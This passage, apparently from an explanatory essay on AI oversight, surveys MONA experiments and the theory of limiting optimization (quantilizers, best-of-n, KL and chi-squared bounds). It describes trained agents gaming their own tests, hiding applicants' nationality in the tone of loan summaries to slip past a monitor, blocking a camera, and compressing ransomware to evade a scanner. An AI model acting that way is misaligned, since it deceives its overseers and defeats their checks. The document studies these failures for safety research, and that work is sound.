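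Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which a multi-step hack would be rewarded, and trained agents on each with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA. They gave both methods the same supervision, so that the methods differed in whether later rewards reached earlier steps. Two of the tasks had two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, as the agent.

In the coding task, the agent reads a short programming problem, such as deciding whether a triangle is isosceles, and writes ten tests for it. It then writes a program, which is scored on the share of those tests it passes, minus a small penalty for long code. A frozen copy of the same model grades the tests on whether each one is valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the problem. The set-up imitates work that people can only partly check, so they depend on the agent for some of the evaluation.

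The model was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues instructed it to be a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, to leave it something to learn. They believe this instruction affected its training in subtle ways. They trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but nearly useless, often because they all had the same answer. For instance, a program that always answers "no" could pass ten tests that all use triangles with three unequal sides. The agent's observed score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests, where the MONA agent did better despite a lower observed score. Farquhar and colleagues show these results as training curves, without exact numbers. They confirmed that both agents tried writing such tests during training,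 so the MONA agent did not do better merely because it never came across the strategy.

The MONA agent could still have cheated within the programming step by writing a program that recognizes each test and prints the stored answer. The penalty for long code discouraged this, but a fix like that requires someone to think of the cheat first.

### Loan decisions

In the loan task, the agent summarizes an application, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. The agent is not supposed to use the applicant's nationality. A second copy of the model reads each summary and deducts up to one point for any hint of nationality. A decision earns +1 if it matches the correct label and −1 otherwise.

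Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that cheating would be rewarded. They labeled each one by whether income exceeded expenses, flipped a random 30 percent of the labels, and then assigned nationalities to match the final labels exactly. Someone who looks only at cash flow is therefore right 70 percent of the time and scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, while someone who uses nationality can score 1.

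The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, and the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002. The agent had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, it mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio and stable employment. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it emphasized how little disposable income was left and suggested checking the teacher's employment history. The decision step had learned to use these cues. When the researchers swapped nationalities throughout the evaluation but kept the correct answers the same, the ordinary agent's score collapsed.

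The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and swapping nationalities made no difference to it. Each result comes from five runs.

### The camera and the boxes

The last task is a small grid, four squares by four in most runs, with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task as soon as it detects a box going in, so the agent should earn only 1. But the agent can first push a box into the camera's line of sight, then put both boxes in the hole and earn 2. The true reward, which the agent never sees, gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second.

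The grid is simple enough to solve exactly, so Farquhar and colleagues could set the horizon to any number of steps. For approval, they used each action's value for an agent that behaves as intended. At a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed one box into the hole and stopped. At longer horizons, it blocked the camera more often.

They then added random noise to the approval to imitate a worse overseer. The short-sighted agent began to fail at the task and needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. In a version with see-through boxes, blocking the camera could take one, two or three boxes, and the safe horizon was longer when the hack needed more. A designer outside a toy world would not know how long the shortest hack is, and would have to guess low.

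The result also held for neural networks trained with PPO, a standard algorithm. Two of three ordinary runs learned to block the camera. MONA runs learned the intended behavior, even when Farquhar and colleagues started them from a network that always cheated.

| Task and measure | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: score on the agent's own tests | Higher | Lower |
| Coding: score on separate, thorough tests | Lower | Higher |
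| Loans: average reward (0.4 is the honest maximum) | Well above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Loans: the same after swapping nationalities | Much lower | Unchanged |
| Camera: reward in use, before the cost of moves | 2 for the learned hack | 1 |
| Camera: true reward, before the cost of moves | 0 for the learned hack | 1 |

In a fourth experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored several ways of colluding, such as coding their spending limits into their opening bids, but always returned to honest bidding, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the training set-up was the cause. Ordinary training evidently did not produce long-range hacks in every environment that allowed them.

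### What the short horizon costs

MONA will almost always earn less observed reward than ordinary training because it does not try to maximize the total. In the loan task it earned as much as 0.6 less, out of a possible 1. The designers did not want the agent to have any of that missing reward, but in a real task nobody can tell how much of it would have come from cheating and how much from skill.

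The standard example of skill is the 37th move in the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, but after the game they called it brilliant. An overseer forecasting the value of each move would have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have found such a move with great difficulty, if at all. There would be no reason to use MONA for Go, because Go has a perfectly specified score, and an overseer with a score as sound as Go's or a proof checker's can keep a long horizon.

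A MONA agent can still surpass its overseer. If the approval for each action equals the value an expert would get from the situation that action leads to, a perfectly optimized agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation, because it always takes the best next step. Imitating the expert would only match the expert's performance. If the approval came from the best possible policy, the agent would be optimal too, but an overseer able to give that approval would have little need for the agent.

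The agent may also find its best next step by trial and error, and nobody has to understand how. A delegated search can therefore be opaque within a step, but it cannot learn an opaque plan that spans several steps, so the length of a step matters. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps safely shorter than any in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They think this might severely restrict a strongly superhuman agent, though nobody knows how much.

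A designer can also compromise by counting the next M rewards in full and replacing all later rewards with approval. Those later rewards then have no direct influence, whereas an ordinary discount only reduces their influence. When M is greater than 1, however, the training of later steps affects earlier ones in ways that Farquhar and colleagues find hard to predict.

### How the overseer may form its approval

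All of this works only if the approval expresses whether the action seems good to the overseer before they see its outcome. If the overseer waits to see how things turn out and approves accordingly, the credit for the early step depends on the outcome again, which rewards the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with the loan task. Instead of having the overseer judge a summary, they had a frozen model read it and make a decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The frozen model could not learn to cooperate with the agent, but the agent still learned to make its summaries sound favorable or unfavorable according to nationality, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. Swapping nationalities again changed the results.

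The overseer can judge actions in several ways that fall between pure opinion and pure outcome. The safest is to approve only actions that would help if the overseer finished the task itself. This is very restrictive, because the agent can only follow plans that the overseer could carry out. A looser rule is to judge how useful an action would be if the agent continued the task, without seeing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect that this will often be the right rule. It lets the overseer approve plans that it could not have executed. The agent may explain its plan first, though this gives it more room to mislead.

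The overseer might instead finish the task itself in an accurate simulator and base its approval of an action on the resulting score. An agent could then learn to lead the overseer to complete a hack unknowingly, as happened with the frozen model. If the agent finishes the task in the simulator, a perfect simulator gives it the same incentives as ordinary training. An imperfect simulator gives it no reason to exploit features of the world that the simulator lacks, but the agent could still exploit the simulator's own flaws. In the parcel company, the overseer could judge whether a proposed set of test days would make a fair test, but it could not run the van program on those days and approve the set that gave the best score.

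Delegating the forecast to a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a team of researchers, is safe only if the overseer can trust the predictor. Traders betting on the reward from a loan summary might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price. Their job is only to predict the reward, so they would not have to report how the agent would get it. The overseer would see the high price, approve, and unknowingly teach the agent to cheat.

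An amplified overseer always relies on forecasts from many copies of a model, and a copy that has become good at predicting scores may not be good at saying what the person would object to. Asking the copies to explain their forecasts helps if they explain honestly. Amplification is meant to secure that honesty round by round, so an error in an early round could make the approval in all later rounds unreliable.

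### A reproduction with learned approval

In the camera experiment, the approval came from an exact calculation of the right values, which no real overseer will have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repackages the published code and examines what happens when a model has to learn the approval instead.

Heath first checked the original contrast using the result files that Farquhar and colleagues released for the neural-network runs. Under ordinary training, the final agent hacked in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. Under MONA with exact approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. This check confirms only what the released files contain, since it did not involve a new full-length training run.

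For the learned version, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled actions. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behavior, and the other the probability that it was part of a hack. Heath used the difference between the two as the approval. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended thing only 11.9 percent of the time.

An agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, as Heath acknowledges. The training runs had between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations ran only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back. A classifier for hacks also requires labeled examples, but MONA is intended for cases in which the overseer doesn't recognize hacks. The experiment does show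 that the good results with exact approval don't automatically carry over to an approximation, and that an approximation may make the agent incompetent before it leads to hacking.

### Where the foresight comes from

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued against short-sighted training in 2020, well before MONA was named. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent works out which actions will have good results, and the designers only need to recognize a good result when it happens. With a short horizon, the overseer must predict in advance what every useful action will lead to. This is harder, just as it is harder to judge a speech from its draft than from the audience's reaction. For AlphaGo, the designers would have had to understand the advantage of each move before the program could learn it, instead of writing a few lines of code to determine who won. Ngo thought this would have delayed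 AlphaGo by years or decades.

Ngo also doubted that the sacrifice buys any safety, and gave a short mathematical argument. Let M(s, a) be any approval function, giving a number for action a in situation s. Define an ordinary reward for moving from s to the next situation s′ as

R = M(s, a) − γ·max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. A far-sighted agent values an action at its reward plus γ times the best value available afterward. If the values afterward are given by M, the subtracted term cancels and the action is worth exactly M(s, a). The far-sighted agent trained on R and the short-sighted agent trained on M therefore have the same best behavior. Any plan that one of them has reason to make, the other has reason to make too.

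In the van example, the approvals were 0.6 for the varied days and 0.5 for the Sundays, and the scores afterward were 0.7 and 1.0. Converting the approvals into ordinary rewards for choosing the days means subtracting the later scores, which gives 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 and 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. When the agent then receives those scores, its totals come back to 0.6 and 0.5. The ordinary rewards are safe only because they subtract in advance whatever the agent stands to gain from an easy test, and a designer could hardly write them without already having the approvals. Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, replied similarly to Ngo that once the overseer has worked out which actions deserve credit, there is no point in converting its answers into rewards and making the agent work that out again.

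The equivalence is correct, so the argument turns to how errors in the two kinds of feedback behave. Shah's main claim was that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic policy optimal, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. An agent rewarded for picking berries may benefit from taking over the world to pick more. An overseer who approves of actions that seem likely to lead to berries would see the attempted takeover and disapprove.

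Ngo answered that overseers who want a capable agent will have to approve of whatever brings valuable results, which often includes acquiring money and influence. An overseer that can recognize when this is bad could also penalize it under ordinary training. Ngo's harder case is an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, planning a good story that contains propaganda for AI. To judge an early paragraph, the overseer has to imagine where the book is going. If it imagines the later paragraphs in enough detail to value them, it reads the propaganda and may be swayed, but if it imagines them only vaguely, it can't reward plans whose success depends on detail. Building a rocket might need more accurate predictions than manipulation does, because somebody has to choose the right bolts months ahead.

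The MONA experiments settle part of this question. With the same supervision, cutting the link to later rewards removed the hacks, although the overseer in the coding task did not try to judge coverage. The trial-run experiment supports Ngo's point to Shah that judging actions after seeing their consequences brings manipulation back. Neither result addresses the examples of the novel and the rocket. Both language tasks had only two steps, and the model had learned from human writing to plan much further ahead before this training began, so little foresight had to be replaced when the horizon was shortened.

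Shah and Ngo also disagreed about whether the overseer or the agent would be more capable. Shah was thinking of iterated amplification, in which the overseer is always more capable than the model in training and can approve of steps for reasons other than their forecast results. An agent could then be superhuman while remaining less capable than its overseer. Ngo agreed that the outcome depends on what amplification can do. If something limits the overseer's ability, it also limits the overseer's forecasts, and short-horizon training will not reward a long plan whose value the overseer cannot forecast.

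Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023) examines nearly the same method, which Holden Karnofsky had explained to him. The AI thinks in isolation for any length of time, then proposes one action. Occasionally, the developers stop the AI before it acts, judge the proposal carefully, and use their verdict to train only the thinking since the previous proposal.

Byrnes accepts that this solves a real but limited problem. Ordinarily, an AI whose slightly manipulative actions succeed unnoticed would get better at them, but here it would not. Auditors would still reward proposals that look better than they are, though Byrnes thinks that is unlikely to end in disaster. The approach does not prevent an AI from acquiring long-term goals. A model that thinks for an hour before each proposal gets practice at planning, and its expectations about the future will usually help it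 guess what the auditors want, so training may strengthen such goals instead of removing them. Farquhar and colleagues have the same reservation about a model that has already become inclined to cheat.

Byrnes's main objection is that this design might limit the AI so much that it could do nothing significant. Byrnes compares the AI to someone who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end before it is sent and that the boss will then judge only the email. Such a writer doesn't care whether the project succeeds, so all progress depends on the auditor's ability to pick out the action that helps.

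Suppose an AI designing an airplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The auditor must recognize that this question matters and a thousand similar ones do not, which could take nearly as much knowledge as designing the airplane. Auditing is harder still when the value of a proposal depends on what the AI doesn't know. For example, an AI might propose spending $225 on a laser safety standard, saying it is unsure of one rule. It may already know the rule, since training rewards proposals that sound good and does not reward honesty about doubt. The auditor can check whether it is unsure of the rule itself, but that doesn't show whether the AI is.

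Amplification offers a partial answer, since assistants can read the whole history of the airplane project and developers can put a lot of effort into each audit because they audit only a fraction of proposals. Shah pointed out in 2025 that mistakes in everyday tasks tend to be recoverable. If an inattentive overseer lets an agent booking a restaurant click the wrong link, both can see the wrong page at the next step and go back. For such tasks, Shah recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. None of this helps much with the agent's private uncertainty, or with a discovery whose value nobody can see until it has worked.

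Byrnes warned that the critique assumes a future AI that learns mainly by planning and trial and error, somewhat as a brain does, and may not apply to systems built on language models. Such models already contain much knowledge about how people carry out projects, and MONA does not remove it. MONA should reduce performance least where the agent mostly needs to do familiar things reliably, and most where it needs to discover something new. Unfortunately, an amplified overseer would delegate a search mainly to make such discoveries.

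### Whether the problem is serious yet

In early 2025, Shah said that there was little serious reward hacking, let alone the multi-step kind, and that developers probably didn't need MONA yet. Farquhar and colleagues similarly recommended better monitoring first and saw MONA as something to study before much more capable systems arrive.

They warned that monitoring can backfire if developers also train against the monitor. In their example, an agent told to make money discovers that it can send ransomware by email, and a simple scanner catches the malicious code. Under ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code until the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit from the later payoff for compressing the code.

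Shah's statement about reward hacking in general no longer holds. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks from the company's training, and the break-ins during its hacking tests followed in 2026. Farquhar and colleagues had argued that current agents did not need MONA, partly because people used them in low-stakes ways, but that reason is now much weaker.

There is less evidence about the multi-step kind. An agent can cheat on a programming test within a single submission, and MONA would not stop that. The break-ins took many steps, but they happened during tests, not training, so they don't show that credit from later rewards taught the models to break in. MONA might not have prevented them either. The people running the tests believed the network was a simulation, and an overseer who shared that belief could have approved every step.

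## Weak optimization near a trusted starting point

Limiting optimization strength protects the overseer even when the overseer misjudges individual steps, because it keeps the search close to a trusted starting process. For the parcel company, that process might be a model that imitates experienced dispatchers writing van programs. If a single program from the model is almost always harmless, the best of ten should be almost always harmless too, and probably better. We can't infer the same about the best of ten million.

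The trusted process is the base distribution. The overseer can calculate how much of its safety the search preserves, though the calculation depends on how the overseer measures optimization strength.

### Three measures of strength

The simplest measure of a search's strength is the number of candidates it considers. Best-of-n, for example, draws n candidates from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score.

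A quantilizer scores everything the base distribution might produce, keeps the top-scoring fraction q, and picks at random within it. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer. In practice, an overseer could draw 1,000 candidates and pick at random among the ten best, which is roughly a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

Reinforcement learning has no list of candidates to count, because training shifts a model's behavior gradually. Developers therefore measure strength by KL divergence. If π₀ is the base distribution and π the optimized one, then

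KL = the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual training objective as the learned reward minus a constant times this KL divergence, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point.

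All three measures can be put on one scale by replacing each candidate with its rank u, which runs from 0 for the worst the base distribution produces to 1 for the best. The base distribution then draws u uniformly between 0 and 1. A quantilizer draws only from the top fraction q, where each u becomes 1/q times as likely, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q). In best-of-n, all n candidates fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Its KL divergence is log n plus (n − 1) times the winner's average log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

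| Search | KL, nats | KL, bits | Most that any output's probability can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 10 times |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 100 times |
| Best of ten million | 15.1 | 21.8 | Ten million times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 100 times |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence from the original model. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can at most pick the better one every time. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, as with long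 texts or whole programs.

### A guarantee that ignores the score

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2015, and proved a guarantee that needs very little. Let D(a) be the probability of candidate a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Candidates below the cutoff get nothing, and those above it get D(a)/q. If one candidate straddles the cutoff, it gets whatever probability is left over, which is at most D(a)/q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every candidate. Now let c(a) be any harm that is never negative. Then

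expected harm = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ D(a)·c(a),

which is 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the practical version. Choosing from the top 10 percent costs at most ten times as much as relying on the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1 percent at most a hundred times as much. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same cap on harm achieves a higher expected score.

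Best-of-n has the same bound, with n in place of 1/q. It can return a only if a is among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n·D(a). Summing over candidates as before shows that the expected harm is at most n times that of the base distribution.

Neither proof assumes anything about the score or requires anyone to know what the harm is, so the bounds hold even if the score ranks the most harmful candidates first.

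Suppose one in a million programs from the dispatcher model is disastrous. With q = 0.01 or n = 100, the chance that one call returns a disastrous program is at most 100 in a million. With n = 10, it is at most 10 in a million. With ten million candidates, the bound is useless, and if the simulator scores the disastrous programs highest, the search returns one of them 99.995 percent of the time. These risks are per call, so they add up when the overseer runs many searches.

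Taylor's guarantee depends on the requirement that harm is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides an action's true value into the stated score and an unstated remainder, and assumes that the remainder averages at least −k under the base distribution. If the remainder can never be positive, Taylor's guarantee holds. If it can be as high as c, the guarantee weakens by (1 − q)/q times c.

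For example, suppose 99 in 100 ordinary actions each do 100 units of unnoticed good, and the hundredth does 9,900 units of unnoticed harm, so the base distribution breaks even. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might pick the harmful action every time and lose 9,900, which is exactly what Carey's formula permits. If the remainder has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, Carey shows that the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or pure imitation, never from a quantilizer in between. Taylor's guarantee therefore suits a van program, whose unstated benefits are small, better than economic policy, where an ordinary decision can do great good or great harm. MIRI listed such cases, along with repeated games, among the situations quantilizers handle badly.

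Carey also tested quantilizers on three video games with deliberately flawed scores. For instance, one score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and the reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The reinforcement learner gamed its score in all three games, and the quantilizers, which learned by imitating only the top-scoring fraction of human play, beat it each time. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. The experiments used small networks and five runs per method, so they provide little evidence about larger systems, but they do show that a safe rule can fail to be useful.

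### Overoptimization curves

The bounds on harm do not show how much a search helps, or when it stops helping. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

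At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on searches with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

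The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the curve peaked at 100 candidates, or 3.6 nats, the search would lose all its gains by 14.5 nats, or about five million candidates. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

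Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy was hardly better than chance. Perhaps surprisingly, a larger language model did not overoptimize sooner than a smaller one. It gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, partly because some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the reward. A well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding little divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score. Adding a KL penalty during training did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty acted like stopping training early, although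 Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Newer training methods adjust the model directly on people's preferences, without building a reward model first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used as the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline in gold score, and may have made it worse.

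Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data shifts the curve. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides one. The gain in true quality grows in proportion to the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

The theory treats the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Moving K nats away from the base distribution can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), however much information the optimizer has. The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the optimizer has no information about any others. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given question, the data help to choose among at most about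 2pM of them, and the best of that many draws is about σ√(2·log(2pM)) above average. Once the gain reaches that level, a larger KL budget does not raise true quality further.

Suppose one answer in a thousand is relevant. Then 300,000 comparisons support about 6.4 nats of optimization, equivalent to choosing the best of roughly 1,600 candidates. Ten times as much data would raise the ceiling on the gain by only about 17 percent. An overseer with a learned score can therefore use the amount of data it has to set the limit on optimization, but it would need far more data to justify a much stronger search.

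Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. It held for both best-of-n and smoother reweighting, with and without noise in the preferences. The theory assumes that quality has a bell-shaped distribution, which excludes rare, enormous values.

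In best-of-n at run time, a finished model generates several answers and a scorer picks one. The effect on true quality varies more than the 2022 curves suggest. According to the summary by Wahi (2026) in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found that as n grows, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. They also developed a way to tune the strength of selection to avoid the decline, but it requires an independent measure of quality.

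Wahi uses an invented model with five possible outputs to show how the pattern depends on where the score is wrong. The base distribution has an average true value of 0.31. In one version, the score overrates two outputs that are rare and poor. Wahi's numbers imply that picking the highest-scoring of eight samples gives an average true value of 0.68, but picking from 100 gives 0.29, which is worse than not searching. In the other version, the score overrates a worthless output that the base distribution already produces half the time, and picking the higher-scoring of just two samples lowers the average true value to 0.18.

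This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes weak optimization is safe because it is weak. Harm is still limited to twice that of the base distribution, which is not much if the base distribution's harm was small. But the search may be making things worse from its first step, and you could not tell from its score.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Gao and colleagues considered a simple explanation for the gap between proxy and gold, in which the proxy is the true value plus independent random error. A search for high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happen to raise the score. If both are bell-shaped with equal variance, half of each gain in score is real. But the true value never falls in this model, and it did fall in the experiments, so the model must be missing something. One possibility is that the errors are not bell-shaped.

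An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve or even an exponential distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that whether a KL limit works depends on how heavy the error's tails are. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the limit lets the true value rise without bound. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the base model.

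Suppose the score's error exceeds any size t (above 1) with probability 1/t², so that an error above 10,000 occurs once in 100 million outputs. A policy could behave exactly like the base distribution 99.9 percent of the time and produce one of these outputs the rest of the time. Its average score would rise by about 20, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.01 nats, because KL averages the change over all outputs and nearly all of them are unchanged. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the outputs with large errors are no better than average, so the policy's true quality does not improve. Rarer and larger errors can produce the same rise in score with an even smaller KL divergence. With an exponential tail, in which an error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), raising the average error by 20 requires a KL divergence of at least about 17 nats.

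A quantilizer limits every output separately. At q = 0.01 no output can become more than 100 times as likely, while the policy in the example makes the freak outputs 100,000 times as likely. The difference is large even without heavy tails. If a van program is disastrous one time in a million, the best of 100 returns such a program at most once in ten thousand calls. A KL limit of 3.6 nats, the same divergence that best-of-100 has, permits a policy that returns one about 31 percent of the time. The overseer can therefore rely on the factor of 100 if it knows that the search was best-of-100, but it has a much weaker guarantee if it knows only that a trained model has moved 3.6 nats from its starting point.

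The quantilizer's guarantee limits harm but does not ensure usefulness. If heavy-tailed errors dominate the top of the ranking, the top 1 percent will be mostly outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores. A quantilizer will then be no more useful than the KL-limited policy, though it will still be unlikely to do much damage.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, which may help explain why KL penalties have worked reasonably well. They warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, since many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed. A delegated search may well have a score with such errors, for instance if a simulator bug occasionally credits a van with thousands of deliveries. Capping the score removes the tail, but bounded error alone is not a strong guarantee. Wahi gives the standard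 inequality: if the error always lies in a range of width W, moving K nats from the starting point changes the average error by at most W√(K/2). Once K reaches 2 nats, as it does for best-of-n at about 20 candidates, this bound is no tighter than W itself.

### Stopping before the peak

If true quality rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger, the overseer cannot tell where to stop, because it sees only the score, which keeps climbing past the peak. It also cannot rely on increasing the strength cautiously and stepping back when trouble appears. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, distinguishes several ways a proxy can fail and argues that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. Selection for lucky errors comes early, and active exploitation of the proxy by the system being optimized comes last, so mild tests would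 give no hint of it.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a stopping rule that does not require observing the true reward. It treats a policy as a point, given by how often the policy takes each action in each situation (its occupancy measure). A reward is then a direction, and a policy earns more by moving that way. The score being optimized and the true reward point in different directions, and the designer must know that the angle between them is at most θ.

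At first the optimizer moves straight along the score's direction. When it reaches an edge of the set of possible policies, it has to slide along that edge. It continues to gain score, but its path is now at an angle to the score's direction. As long as that angle plus θ is less than 90 degrees, the path also increases the true reward, provided the true reward's direction is within θ of the score's. Once the sum reaches 90 degrees, that increase is no longer guaranteed, and the optimizer should stop. If θ is 30 degrees, for example, it should stop when its path is 60 degrees from the score's direction, where the score climbs at half its initial rate.

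Karwowski and colleagues proved that this rule avoids the decline altogether and is, in a certain sense, the best possible in the worst case. But if the true angle is larger than the θ the designer assumed, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. They suggest that a designer might estimate the angle for a learned score from the learning method and the amount of data. For a handwritten score, there may be little to estimate it from. Measuring a large model's occupancy also takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.

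### Planning for the worst score

A more cautious designer can use the score only as evidence about the true reward, and optimize for the worst reward that the evidence allows. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) define this evidence in terms of correlation. A score is r-correlated with the true reward if the two have correlation r over the actions that a trusted reference policy takes. This implies nothing about actions that the reference policy never takes, and a strong optimizer is likely to search for those. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize the policy for moving away from the reference policy, as measured by chi-squared divergence. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so chi-squared divergence reacts much more strongly when a rare output becomes common.

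Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further. Their method imagines an adversary who may choose any reward with correlation r to the score, and trains the policy to do as well as possible against that choice. The adversary's best move has an exact formula, so the method does not have to search for it. The result is a lower bound on the policy's true improvement over the reference policy. With score and true reward both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and with S for the policy's average score and χ² for its chi-squared divergence, the bound is

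true gain ≥ r·S − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − S²).

For a single decision, this gives an idea of how strong a search a given score can justify. Suppose the search is a quantilizer and the score is bell-shaped, with a correlation of 0.9 to the true reward, which is better than most overseers could expect.

| Fraction kept, q | Average score, S | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.64 |
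| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | None (−1.8) |

Even a correlation of 0.9 guarantees a gain only under weak optimization. The guarantee is best when the quantilizer keeps about the top fifth, and it disappears somewhere between the top 5 percent and the top 1 percent. With a correlation below about 0.6, no quantilizer has a guaranteed gain on such a score. The table assumes that an adversary chooses the reward, so real results should usually be better.

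In experiments on five environments, Liu and colleagues found that their policies performed better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and that their performance varied less as the correlation changed. When designers know which features the true reward depends on, a variant of the method also shows which of those features the adversary would exploit. As with Karwowski's angle, the designer has to supply r, and the bound fails completely if the policy does anything the reference policy never does.

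Chi-squared divergence falls between the other limits in strictness. The next table sets each limit at the level best-of-100 reaches and gives the largest chance of a one-in-a-million disaster that the limit alone would permit.

| Limit | Level for best-of-100 | Largest permitted chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in any output's probability | 100 times | 0.01 percent |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | 0.7 percent |
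| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 31 percent |

### Limiting training, selection and prompts

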